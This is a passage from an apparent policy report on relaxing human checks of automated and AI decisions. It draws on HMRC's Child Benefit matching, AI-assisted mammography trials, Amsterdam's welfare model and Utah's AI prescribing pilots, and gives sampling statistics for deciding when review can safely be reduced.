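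Two reviewers are especially likely to relax if each thinks the other's check is the serious one. The first may treat the job as a quick filter before the real check, and the second may assume that a careful reader has already passed everything still in the queue. An agency can counter this by measuring each reviewer's catch rate separately and by hiding the first reviewer's decisions from the second. It should also measure these rates after adding the second check, because earlier figures may no longer apply.

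Managers can make the same mistake when they design a process. They may drop an early check because a later one exists, without considering what happens to people before the later check takes place.

### How HMRC lost its second check

HMRC used data matching, not AI, to search for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad. The search is still an unusually clear test of redundancy because HMRC ran it first with a second check and then without one.

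For the 2024 pilot, the Home Office compared a random sample of 200,000 claimants with its airline data and returned 4,262 matches. It warned against relying on travel data alone. HMRC removed 79 matches for reasons such as an existing enquiry. The payroll check, which looked for signs of a continuing job in the UK, cleared another 527, or 12% of the original matches, before HMRC stopped anyone's payments.

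This redundancy was well designed because airlines and employers supply their data separately, and the two sources go wrong for different reasons. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one family in the later rollout who never boarded their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. A parent's next payslip could show that the family had not left, which the airline data could not show.

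The check took judgement, however. Staff had to allow for gaps in pay, workplace pensions, overseas employers and company directors, whose payroll records are weaker evidence of where they live. Because only temporary staff were available for the rollout, operational and policy staff at a workshop in May 2025 moved the check to the end of the process. UK Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2025) gives the Treasury's explanation from November 2025 that HMRC left the check out "in order to streamline the process" and expected to test employment status during any later enquiry. That is compatible with the staffing explanation HMRC gave the National Audit Office, but only the staffing explanation accounts for why the process needed streamlining. A late check could still correct the final decision, but only after the family had lost the money.

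At about the same time, the travel data was also extended from one year to five, and the same workshop agreed a longer letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, who were probably most of those affected. The letter had 14 pages and 73 questions, compared with 14 questions in the pilot. This made it harder for eligible people to correct a mistake when HMRC was starting to make more of them.

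Several people and bodies could have objected. HMRC told the auditors that staff made each suspension by hand, but without the payroll check those staff had little to compare the travel data with. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but it did not oversee how HMRC used the results, and HMRC did not tell it about the changes because it considered them internal. No single senior official at HMRC was responsible for the scheme. This arrangement made it easy for the people involved to assume that others were watching, though nobody has shown that they relaxed for that reason.

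### What the payroll check was worth

The National Audit Office compared the pilot with the first rollout by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those that the payroll check cleared.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before any suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
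| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The National Audit Office's summary figure of over 8,000 eligible claimants leaves out the people the late payroll check cleared. Including them, 14,156 suspensions were apparently wrongful, or 59% of the total.

The missing check can't explain the fall in ineligible cases from 54% to 38%, because both percentages include the people whom the payroll check cleared, so the timing of the check doesn't affect them. HMRC attributes the fall to letting claimants confirm their eligibility by phone, without documents, once the problems emerged. It also says that the simplified payroll check it used in the rollout was less robust and gave claimants the benefit of the doubt. The auditors think the phone calls probably lowered the standard of proof. The longer data window may also have contributed, since it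 brought in old absences and claims for children born after the absence had ended.

The pilot's 54% is also an imperfect measure of who had emigrated, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply. The Detail reports that about 14% of the pilot cases that HMRC judged ineligible were later overturned on appeal. The true gap between the pilot and the rollout could be larger or smaller than 16 points.

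The table allows a rough estimate of how well the payroll check worked. If everyone it cleared in the pilot was eligible, it caught 527 of 1,938 wrong matches, or 27%. In the rollout, the simplified version caught 38%. If HMRC had kept the check at the start, it would have spared between 3,000 people (at the pilot's rate of clearing matches) and 5,300 (at the rollout's rate). At least 8,800 eligible claimants would still have lost their payments.

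The check was valuable, but much weaker than its reputation after the scandal suggests. Its main limitation was that payroll records cannot clear a parent who is self-employed or has no job. The Detail reports that people who are self-employed or on benefits make up most of the cases. The scheme had never included a second check for them before suspension, even in the pilot.

The pilot also gave HMRC too much confidence. Its 61% ineligibility rate encouraged HMRC to suspend payments immediately, but that rate came from cases that had already been through the payroll check. HMRC then removed the check and kept the immediate suspensions, which is close to what Sagan meant by overcompensation.

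### HMRC's repairs and restart

HMRC opened between 200 and 450 enquiries a week in August 2025, then expanded quickly. It recognised the problem in mid-October, when calls from claimants were rising and reporters and MPs were raising cases. HMRC opened almost 10,000 enquiries in the two weeks from 13 October, about two-fifths of the whole rollout.

HMRC decided on 29 October to bring back the payroll check, and stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month. It trained the temporary staff to use a simplified version, although it had earlier judged the check too complicated for them. They finished checking the open cases by mid-November, and HMRC automatically restored and backdated payments to the people they cleared. HMRC could therefore have used a simpler check from the start, but some ineligible people would have kept their payments for longer.

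The second rollout began in March 2026. HMRC restored a payroll check at the start and gave claimants a month to respond before suspending payments, and another month before a final decision. HMRC and the Home Office also addressed some faults in the travel data. The Home Office added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, so someone who flew out and came back by sea is less likely to look like an emigrant. HMRC excluded Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to Ireland, as well as claims for children born after the absence.

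These changes protect different people. The extra travel records reduce false matches, the payroll check clears employees, and the month's notice gives everyone else a chance to object before losing money. Only the notice helps a self-employed parent whose travel record is wrong.

HMRC at first limited itself to 50 new enquiries a week, about 1% of the number in its busiest week the previous October, and raised this to 100 in the second half of April. A separate team checked the handling of every case. If that team sees only the same records as the original caseworker, it will catch the caseworker's mistakes but not errors in the records themselves. Staff also phoned and texted claimants to offer help and find out whether they had understood the process, and those conversations could reveal mistakes that neither the travel data nor the payroll records would show.

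## Can AI safely replace one of two human checks?

HMRC dropped its early payroll check without testing what would happen to claimants. Breast cancer screening is changing more cautiously. Many European public programmes have two radiologists read every scan, and researchers have spent years testing whether AI can do part of that work. Unlike the systems in Michigan and Australia and at HMRC, this AI uses machine learning, trained on large collections of past scans.

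### How double reading works

In double reading, two radiologists separately examine the same mammograms (breast X-rays). European guidelines recommend this, but several countries have too few experienced radiologists to keep it up, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how Germany settles disagreements between radiologists. If either radiologist sees something suspicious, the case goes to a consensus conference, where the two radiologists and a head radiologist decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In the UK, a third expert or a panel makes the final decision when the first two disagree.

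Either reader can therefore flag a scan, which reduces missed cancers, but a group has to agree before the woman is recalled, which limits false alarms. Of every 1,000 women in the German study, about 118 had their scans discussed at a conference, 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer. Double reading still misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures from 2011 to 2016 in which screening detected only about 70% of them.

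### Three ways to add AI

The AI can act as the second reader, with people settling any disagreement between it and the radiologist. The ScreenTrustCAD study tested this by having two radiologists and an AI read the same scans. As Eisemann and colleagues summarise it, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. But both radiologists still read every scan, so the study could not show how carefully one of them would read without a colleague.

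*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar simulation with Google's AI and scans from the UK's National Health Service (NHS). In the simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. The researchers then ran the AI on live cases at 12 sites without letting its output affect anyone, a method called silent running. The live scans differed enough from the old ones that the AI's threshold for flagging a scan needed resetting. If the AI had already replaced a radiologist, patients would have been exposed to that fault.

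Another option is to have the AI score each scan first, then send low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two.

The AI can also be a safety net that warns radiologists only after they have passed a scan. If it rates the scan as highly suspicious, it marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist decides whether to reconsider.

These designs leave different protections in place when the AI fails. Suppose a software fault makes the AI rate every scan as low risk. If the AI is the second reader or the sorter, only one radiologist would check each scan, and with a sorter, the low score might reassure that radiologist. If the AI is a safety net added to double reading, two radiologists still read every scan, and the programme loses only the extra alerts. The safety net is therefore the most cautious choice for early deployment, but it also saves the least work.

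### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on removing a reader comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of the sorter. When its final results appeared, no other randomised trial of AI-supported screening had reported any, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI scored scans from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists. It also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas.

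The table combines the final results with detection and workload figures from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers that appeared after screening, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
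| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | – | 44% lower |

A 44% cut in readings implies that nearly nine in ten scans had a single human reader. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the recall rate was slightly higher with AI (2.2%) than without it (2.0%), and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

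### Why cancers between screenings are the real test

The 29% rise in cancers found with AI does not prove that screening misses fewer dangerous ones. Some of the extra cancers would have been caught in time at the next screening, and some would never have caused harm. The detection rate also leaves out any cancer that both the AI and the radiologist miss, because nobody knows about it yet.

Those cancers are found later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Interval cancers are a better test of safety because they include the cancers that screening missed and that grew fast enough to matter.

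Based on the published rates, screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). So most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or never caused trouble, unless the AI group happened to have more cancer to begin with. This also makes the rise in sensitivity less impressive, because sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Finding more harmless cancers therefore raises it. With 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

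ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% drop in interval cancers as an effect of the AI. The trial can't establish that, because its results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. It was designed to answer a more modest question, which was whether AI-supported screening was unacceptably worse. The researchers had set the limit at 20% more interval cancers, so the AI passed, but narrowly. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the range would have stretched to about 33% more and the AI would have failed.

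A 20% limit is also looser than it sounds, because many interval cancers were not visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found signs of cancer in only 31%. If the same share applied in Sweden, an 18% rise in interval cancers could mean that the number of visible cancers missed at screening had risen by 58%.

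That is the pessimistic end of the range, and the rest of the evidence is more favourable. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond two centimetres or spread to nearby tissue (38 against 48). The sorter was therefore probably at least as safe as double reading in this programme, though this conclusion rests on one trial of one version of the software.

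*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of an AI that also scores scans up to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the newer version would therefore send more of those cancers to two readers. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. Even an upgrade that looks like an improvement changes which women get a second reader, so a programme should treat it as a new early deployment.

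### The German study and its safety net

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists still read every scan, so PRAIM tests the value of adding AI to double reading and doesn't show whether removing a reader is safe. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI.

The software tagged about 57% of scans as normal and set up a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. This is what happened to those suspicious scans among the 260,739 women in the AI group:

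| Stage | Number of women |
|---|---|
| AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist passed the scan and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The screening programme recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors confirmed cancer | 204 |

The safety net helped detect 204 cancers, about 12% of those found in the AI group. About 38% of the recalls that followed an accepted alert led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in that group. Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

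The radiologists also used their own judgment, rejecting more than half of the alerts. About half of the cases where they accepted an alert were then dropped, at the conference or in a later discussion. The study's 2025 results could not show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were cancers, because finding out takes two to three years of follow-up. If many were, the radiologists stuck too firmly to their first answers.

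People also caught some of the AI's mistakes, finding 20 cancers in the AI group in scans that the software had tagged as normal. The rate was 1.3 per 10,000 such scans, compared with 2.3 in the control group, where radiologists read without the software. Chance or differences between the cases may explain the gap. Automation bias could too, since a "normal" tag may make a reader less careful, but it may be a weaker explanation because radiologists in the AI group sent a similar share of these scans to a conference and recalled slightly more of the women.

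Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, reading work would have fallen by 57% and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. But fully automating these scans would have left radiologists no chance to notice if the AI began tagging cancers as normal.

### Why it matters that radiologists chose when to use the AI

In PRAIM, the radiologists decided for each scan whether to use the AI software. Some could see which scans were tagged "normal" in their work list, read those with the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They had practical reasons for this. For example, the AI software could not zoom in on all four images at once for much of the study. But this put more of the easy scans in the AI group and more of the difficult ones in the control group.

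The researchers had to correct for this in their analysis. They estimated how likely each scan was to be read with AI, given who the radiologists were and whether the AI had tagged the scan as normal. They gave the most weight to scans that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it.

| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
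| Cancers found per 1,000 women, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

More than half of the headline gain in detection therefore comes from the correction, which also turns a clear rise in recalls into a slight fall. The correction is reasonable, and the results held up when the researchers tried other methods. But it cannot account for unrecorded factors that influenced the radiologists' choices. MASAI avoids this problem because women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI support. MASAI also found more cancers with AI, so the German gain is probably real, but its size is less certain.

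More than half of that gain was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Treating a growth that would never have caused problems is one of the harms of screening, which is another reason to wait for the interval cancer results.

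### The UK's trial

In November 2026, the UK launched EDITH, a £10 million trial of AI-assisted breast cancer screening that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The NHS will change its screening only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as current practice, according to 张's report for Xinhua, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026).

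The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups. One has ordinary double reading. In another, the AI replaces the second reader and looks for cancers that the first reader missed. In the third, the AI sorts the scans, and those with a very high score always go to arbitration. Each centre is randomly assigned a method for each clinic day, so radiologists can't choose which scans to read with AI, the way radiologists in Germany did. If the AI can't read a scan, for instance because of breast implants, two people read it.

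Each centre also starts with a short set-up period in which two experts read every scan as usual but can also see the AI's result, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). This lets staff learn how the AI behaves before a reader is removed.

EDITH's main analysis will compare how many cancers are found and how many women are recalled, before the interval cancers are known. Those will be reported in a final analysis after another screening round or more than three years of follow-up, probably in the early 2030s. If the detection figures are good, the NHS could face pressure to expand AI reading several years before it has the safety results. Staff shortages add to that pressure, although the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* warns that the trial won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

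### What carries over to other services

Mistakes in screening are usually discovered eventually, unlike mistakes in most other services. A woman whose cancer was missed will probably see a doctor within a few years, and researchers can trace her through medical records. No similar record exists of people wrongly refused a benefit, and most of the people Michigan wrongly accused never appealed.

This affects how developers build the AI as well as how they test it. Vara's developers could use biopsy results and later screenings to check what the scans had shown. A benefits agency is more likely to have its own past decisions, and a model that learns from those may repeat the agency's mistakes.

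A benefits agency could still run a trial like MASAI if it thoroughly rechecked the decisions in both groups, though the hard part would be establishing the right answer for each claim. The trial might not need to be very large, because errors in benefit decisions can be much more common than interval cancers. The invented agency lets through about 200 errors in every 10,000 claims, so fewer than 9,000 claims would contain as many errors as there were interval cancers in MASAI.

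Reading mammograms is also a narrow task. The radiologist and the AI look at the same kind of image and answer much the same question each time. A benefits officer may have to combine wages, housing costs and family circumstances under changing rules, using records that may be wrong. A trial of AI on simple wage checks would therefore provide little evidence of how it handles self-employed claimants.

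The way screening programmes respond to an alert would be easier to copy. In PRAIM, an alert led only to another look, and a woman went through several more checks before anyone treated her. But HMRC stopped people's payments because of a travel match. To protect claimants, a benefits agency could have an officer decide each claim first, then use a safety net to alert the officer to refusals that look wrong.

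Finally, every version of screening tested in these trials kept a skilled reader. Radiologists read hundreds of images a week, and most of those in the trials had presumably learned to do so without AI, though their skills may fade as they come to rely on it. Many benefit decisions get only one human check, which temporary staff may do. MASAI compared one or two radiologists using AI with two working without it, so its results don't support replacing a benefits agency's only reviewer with AI.

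## How should a service move from checking every case to checking a sample?

Breast screening programmes have spent years on trials before letting AI take over a reader's work. Most public services will want to relax their checks sooner, because an AI saves little time while staff still review everything it does. The usual method is a staged rollout, in which the service widens the AI's use or loosens supervision of it one step at a time, and only if the results so far justify it.

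### Five stages

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The AI processes live cases, but nobody acts on its output | Differences between live and test data, and disagreements with staff | How staff and the public will react to the output |
| Limited live test | Staff use the output on a small number of real cases | Effects on staff, workload and the people concerned | Rare faults |
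| Full review | A person approves every decision before it takes effect | How often reviewers find an error | Errors that reviewers miss |
| Review after the fact | Decisions take effect, and a person checks all of them soon afterwards | Problems that appear only when nobody checks first | Errors that reviewers miss |
| Sampling | A person checks a small share of past decisions | Whether the error rate has become much worse | Rare faults, and most individual errors |

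In silent running, the software stores the AI's answers but hides them from staff, and the service later compares them with the staff's decisions. This is how the NHS researchers discovered that their mammogram AI needed a new threshold before it could work on live scans. When the AI and the staff disagree, somebody has to find out which is wrong. They also need to recheck some of the cases where the two agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

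Silent running is least informative for fraud detection. If the AI flags a claimant whom staff would have left alone, someone has to investigate to find out whether it was right, and then the test is no longer silent.

Reviewing every case before a decision takes effect protects people differently from reviewing cases afterwards, even though both may use the same staff and records. A doctor who checks yesterday's prescriptions can correct a poor choice of acne cream before it does much harm, but may be too late to prevent harm from a drug that interacts badly with another. Reviewers are also probably less willing to reverse a decision that has taken effect, because that is more work than rejecting a proposal.

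The last step removes most of the protection. With full review, the invented agency's staff catch 300 of the AI's 500 monthly errors. If they checked a random 5% of decisions instead, they would catch about 15, and the other 485 would reach claimants. To let through no more errors than full review does, the agency would need an AI that was wrong about 2% of the time rather than 5%. It should therefore move to sampling only if it would accept the AI's error rate with no reviewer.

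### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a live test contradicted a promising result on past cases. Smart Check was a machine-learning model that scored welfare applications to select which ones staff should investigate. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier claims, and left out nationality, age and gender. The first version still wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people. The developers narrowed this gap by giving the training cases different weights.

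In 2023 the city tried the new version on about 1,600 real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. The city abandoned the project that November. It estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

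Some of the reversal may have been chance, because 1,600 applications contain few wrongly flagged people in each group. The city still had good reason to stop, because a model that leads to more investigations without finding more problems isn't worth using even if it is fair. The test cost over €330 per live application, which is expensive for research but cheap compared with the settlements in Australia. It also burdened applicants, some of whom presumably faced an investigation because of a faulty score.

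### The UK's test on Universal Credit

The DWP's model for choosing Universal Credit claims to review was also in a limited live test in November 2026. Staff will still make the decisions, but researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants, according to IBTimes UK. A review takes time and can be stressful, even for someone whose claim turns out to be correct.

The test could produce figures that the department has not yet given. In October, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, what proportion staff had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as sex or race. In its reply, recorded by UK Parliament, the department said that AI makes no direct referrals and gave none of the rates. Now that a model helps to select claims for review, the same questions apply to those reviews.

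A good test would compare three groups of claims: those the model picked, those the department picked in its usual way, and those chosen at random. Staff would review all of them without knowing how each was chosen. Only the random group can show how many mistakes the model overlooks. The groups need to be fairly large. If staff found a mistake in 30% of the claims selected in the usual way and 36% of those selected by the model, 500 reviews of each would be only just enough to distinguish the difference from chance.

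### How many clean cases are enough?

Once every decision goes to a reviewer, the service has to decide how many it should check before relaxing. Suppose that the AI gets a share $p$ of cases wrong, and that reviewers would notice every error. The chance of finding none in $n$ randomly chosen cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

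$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a service checks 100 cases and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of finding no errors in 100 cases would be less than one in twenty. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

But reviewers miss some errors. If their catch rate is $c$, they find errors in only a share $cp$ of cases, so the limit rises to $3/(cn)$.

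| Cases checked, with no error found | Limit if reviewers catch all errors | Limit if they catch 60% | Limit if they catch 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2% | 4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1% | 2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught the hardest type of error 31% of the time, which is the rate used in the last column. A service can't tell which column to use until it has tested its reviewers by inserting errors into the cases they check.

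Most services will find some errors, which raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 for one error, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. If the invented agency's reviewers found two errors in 250 cases, the limit would be $6.3/(0.6 \times 250)$, or about 4%.

The same rule applies to silent running. Suppose the AI and the staff agree on 9,300 of 10,000 claims, and experts recheck 300 of these and find nothing wrong. Even if the experts make no errors, up to 1% of the 9,300 claims (93) could still be mistakes made by both the AI and the staff.

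Managers can easily misuse the rule by restarting the count after every error. An AI that is wrong 2% of the time has only a 13% chance of getting its first 100 cases right. But if the service keeps checking until it sees 100 correct decisions in a row, the same AI will pass after 327 cases on average. The service should therefore fix the number of cases in advance and count every error it finds among them.

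The rule also works only if later cases resemble the ones that reviewers checked. A service that starts with volunteers or simple claims learns little about other people or harder claims. Cases from the same person also can't all count as separate tests. Ten renewals for one patient with an incorrect allergy record are closer to one test than to ten.

### Rare harms and small groups

A sample is a weak alarm for uncommon errors. If 2% of decisions are wrong, the chance that a weekly sample of 50 contains at least one wrong decision is

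$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

The sample therefore contains no errors in more than a third of weeks. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, they have a 45% chance of reporting at least one in a given week. Over four weeks that chance rises to 91%, so a service should look at the running total as well as the latest week.

Serious harms often affect far fewer than 2% of cases. To be confident that a harm affects fewer than one case in 1,000, a service needs to review 3,000 cases without finding it, or 5,000 if reviewers catch 60% of errors. At 50 cases a week, reviewing 5,000 would take nearly two years. It makes more sense to identify the cases that could cause serious harm, keep checking all of them, and sample the rest. The service can also look for harm outside its own reviews, for instance by asking pharmacists and hospitals to report problems.

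Small groups need their own samples for a similar reason. A group that makes up 2% of claimants will average one case in a weekly sample of 50, and will have none in 36% of weeks. It would take almost six years to collect the 300 error-free cases needed to show that the group's error rate is below 1%. The overall error rate would also be a poor guide to how the AI treats this group. If the AI were wrong about 2% of everyone else's claims and a quarter of this group's, the overall rate would still be only about 2.5%.

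The agency could instead draw 300 cases from that group alone. It would then have to give those cases less weight when it calculated the overall rate, because the group would be overrepresented. It also has to decide which groups to sample before it knows where the faults are. It could sensibly start with claimants who have unusual records, such as people who often cross a land border, and with groups protected by discrimination law.

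### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is rolling out AI prescribing in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI under supervision. The first prescribing pilot, run by the company Doctronic, went live in December 2025, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*.

A patient proves their identity, photographs their pill bottle or an old label, and answers the AI's questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. The AI also checks Surescripts, a national prescription database. It then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

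The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the contract that the parties signed in October 2025, reduces doctors' review of AI-driven prescription renewals in stages. Doctors approve each renewal for the first 250 patients in total, then review every decision after it is made for the next 1,000 patients. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* described a much stricter requirement, under which doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication.

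The approved drugs fall into at least nine classes, so the press version would have meant checking over 2,000 prescriptions before the AI issued any by itself. Under the contract, the average class gets about 28 patients. Even if reviewers caught every error, 28 clean cases would only show that the error rate for that class was below about 10%. Drugs that can cause serious bleeding, such as apixaban, are in one of the smaller classes and probably get fewer than 28 patients.

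The contract lists what Doctronic must measure before moving on, including how often the AI approves a request and how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no pass marks. The approval rate is also a poor measure of safety, because an AI that approved everything would score 100%.

### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a clinician needs to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works at each refill, and that patients who are not reassessed may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Members also objected that the state had not involved them until the system was live (Cabrera, 2026, *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program*).

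The state refused a day later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), two officials pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They promised the second phase would begin only after the first had shown consistent safety, and said the state could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. But the contract sets no pass marks, so it is hard to say what would count as missing a benchmark.

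The reply answers the demand for immediate suspension well, since the AI could not yet issue anything without a doctor, but it answers the board's concern about what happens later less well. The American College of Physicians argued that agreement between the AI and reviewing doctors does not by itself show that the tool is safe to work independently.

Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made the state's strongest argument in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which was that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny either. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a doctor's approval. The board was therefore comparing the AI with a careful reassessment that many patients never receive. But the Office also conceded that missing information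 matters most for long-term illness, which the pilot covers. It added that nobody can yet describe the safety of AI renewals with confidence, partly because the patients chose to take part and may differ from others.

### Doctronic's first results

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team that tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses, and there was no robust evidence yet of benefits to patients.

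Results for the first five months followed in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it did not recommend for renewal.

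A second doctor saw only the cases where the first had doubts, so the second opinion could only raise the agreement rate, which makes the 97% less reassuring. The first doctor agreed with the AI about 85% of the time, counting both renewals and refusals. A fairer check would also send the second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved.

The numbers were also small. If the five months had covered 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and about five of those would have had neither doctor's endorsement. The true rate of such renewals could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent review.

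The other problem is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, which a larger sample would not change. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not their recent kidney tests or a hospital's note about stopping a drug. If the patient doesn't mention these, the AI and the doctor both miss them. In its May memo, the Office therefore proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full medical records or have a free video appointment. It did not propose requiring either, because it expected that a requirement would exclude patients who have no regular doctor.

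The memo also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the approved list. For apixaban and two other drugs that raise the risk of bleeding, it proposed warning questions before every refill, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and further reviews twice a year. These changes came from concerns that pharmacists and doctors on the state's boards had raised about the drug list, not from errors in the sample. When experts can foresee a harm, a rule works sooner than any amount of sampling and can take effect before anyone is hurt.

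The state has since set up a joint working group with the board. The group will need to settle what the second phase involves, because Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases, while the contract calls for a review of every decision. If 1,000 patients each had one renewal and reviewers found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.3% with a full review and 3% with a 10% sample.

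### Nolla's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot by Nolla Health in which an AI issues new prescriptions, not just renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes its stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample every week. This time, the company consulted the medical board before the launch.

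A hundred patients is a small trial for new prescriptions, which are usually riskier than renewals. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with over 96% of its AI's recommendations, so the first stage should produce up to about four disagreements. Four in 100 would be compatible with a true disagreement rate from 1% to 10%. The state could reasonably accept that uncertainty here because the possible harm is limited. The AI treats only adults whose acne is not severe, and it chooses from a fixed set of creams and other skin treatments.

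A rarer danger is that a patient has something more serious than acne and the AI misses it. If this happened with one patient in 1,000, the chance of at least one such case would be only 10% among the first 100 patients and 39% among 500. The pilot would probably move to weekly sampling before one appeared. Nolla could test for this beforehand by giving the AI photographs of conditions that resemble acne, just as an agency tests its reviewers with known errors.

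### When to stop or step back

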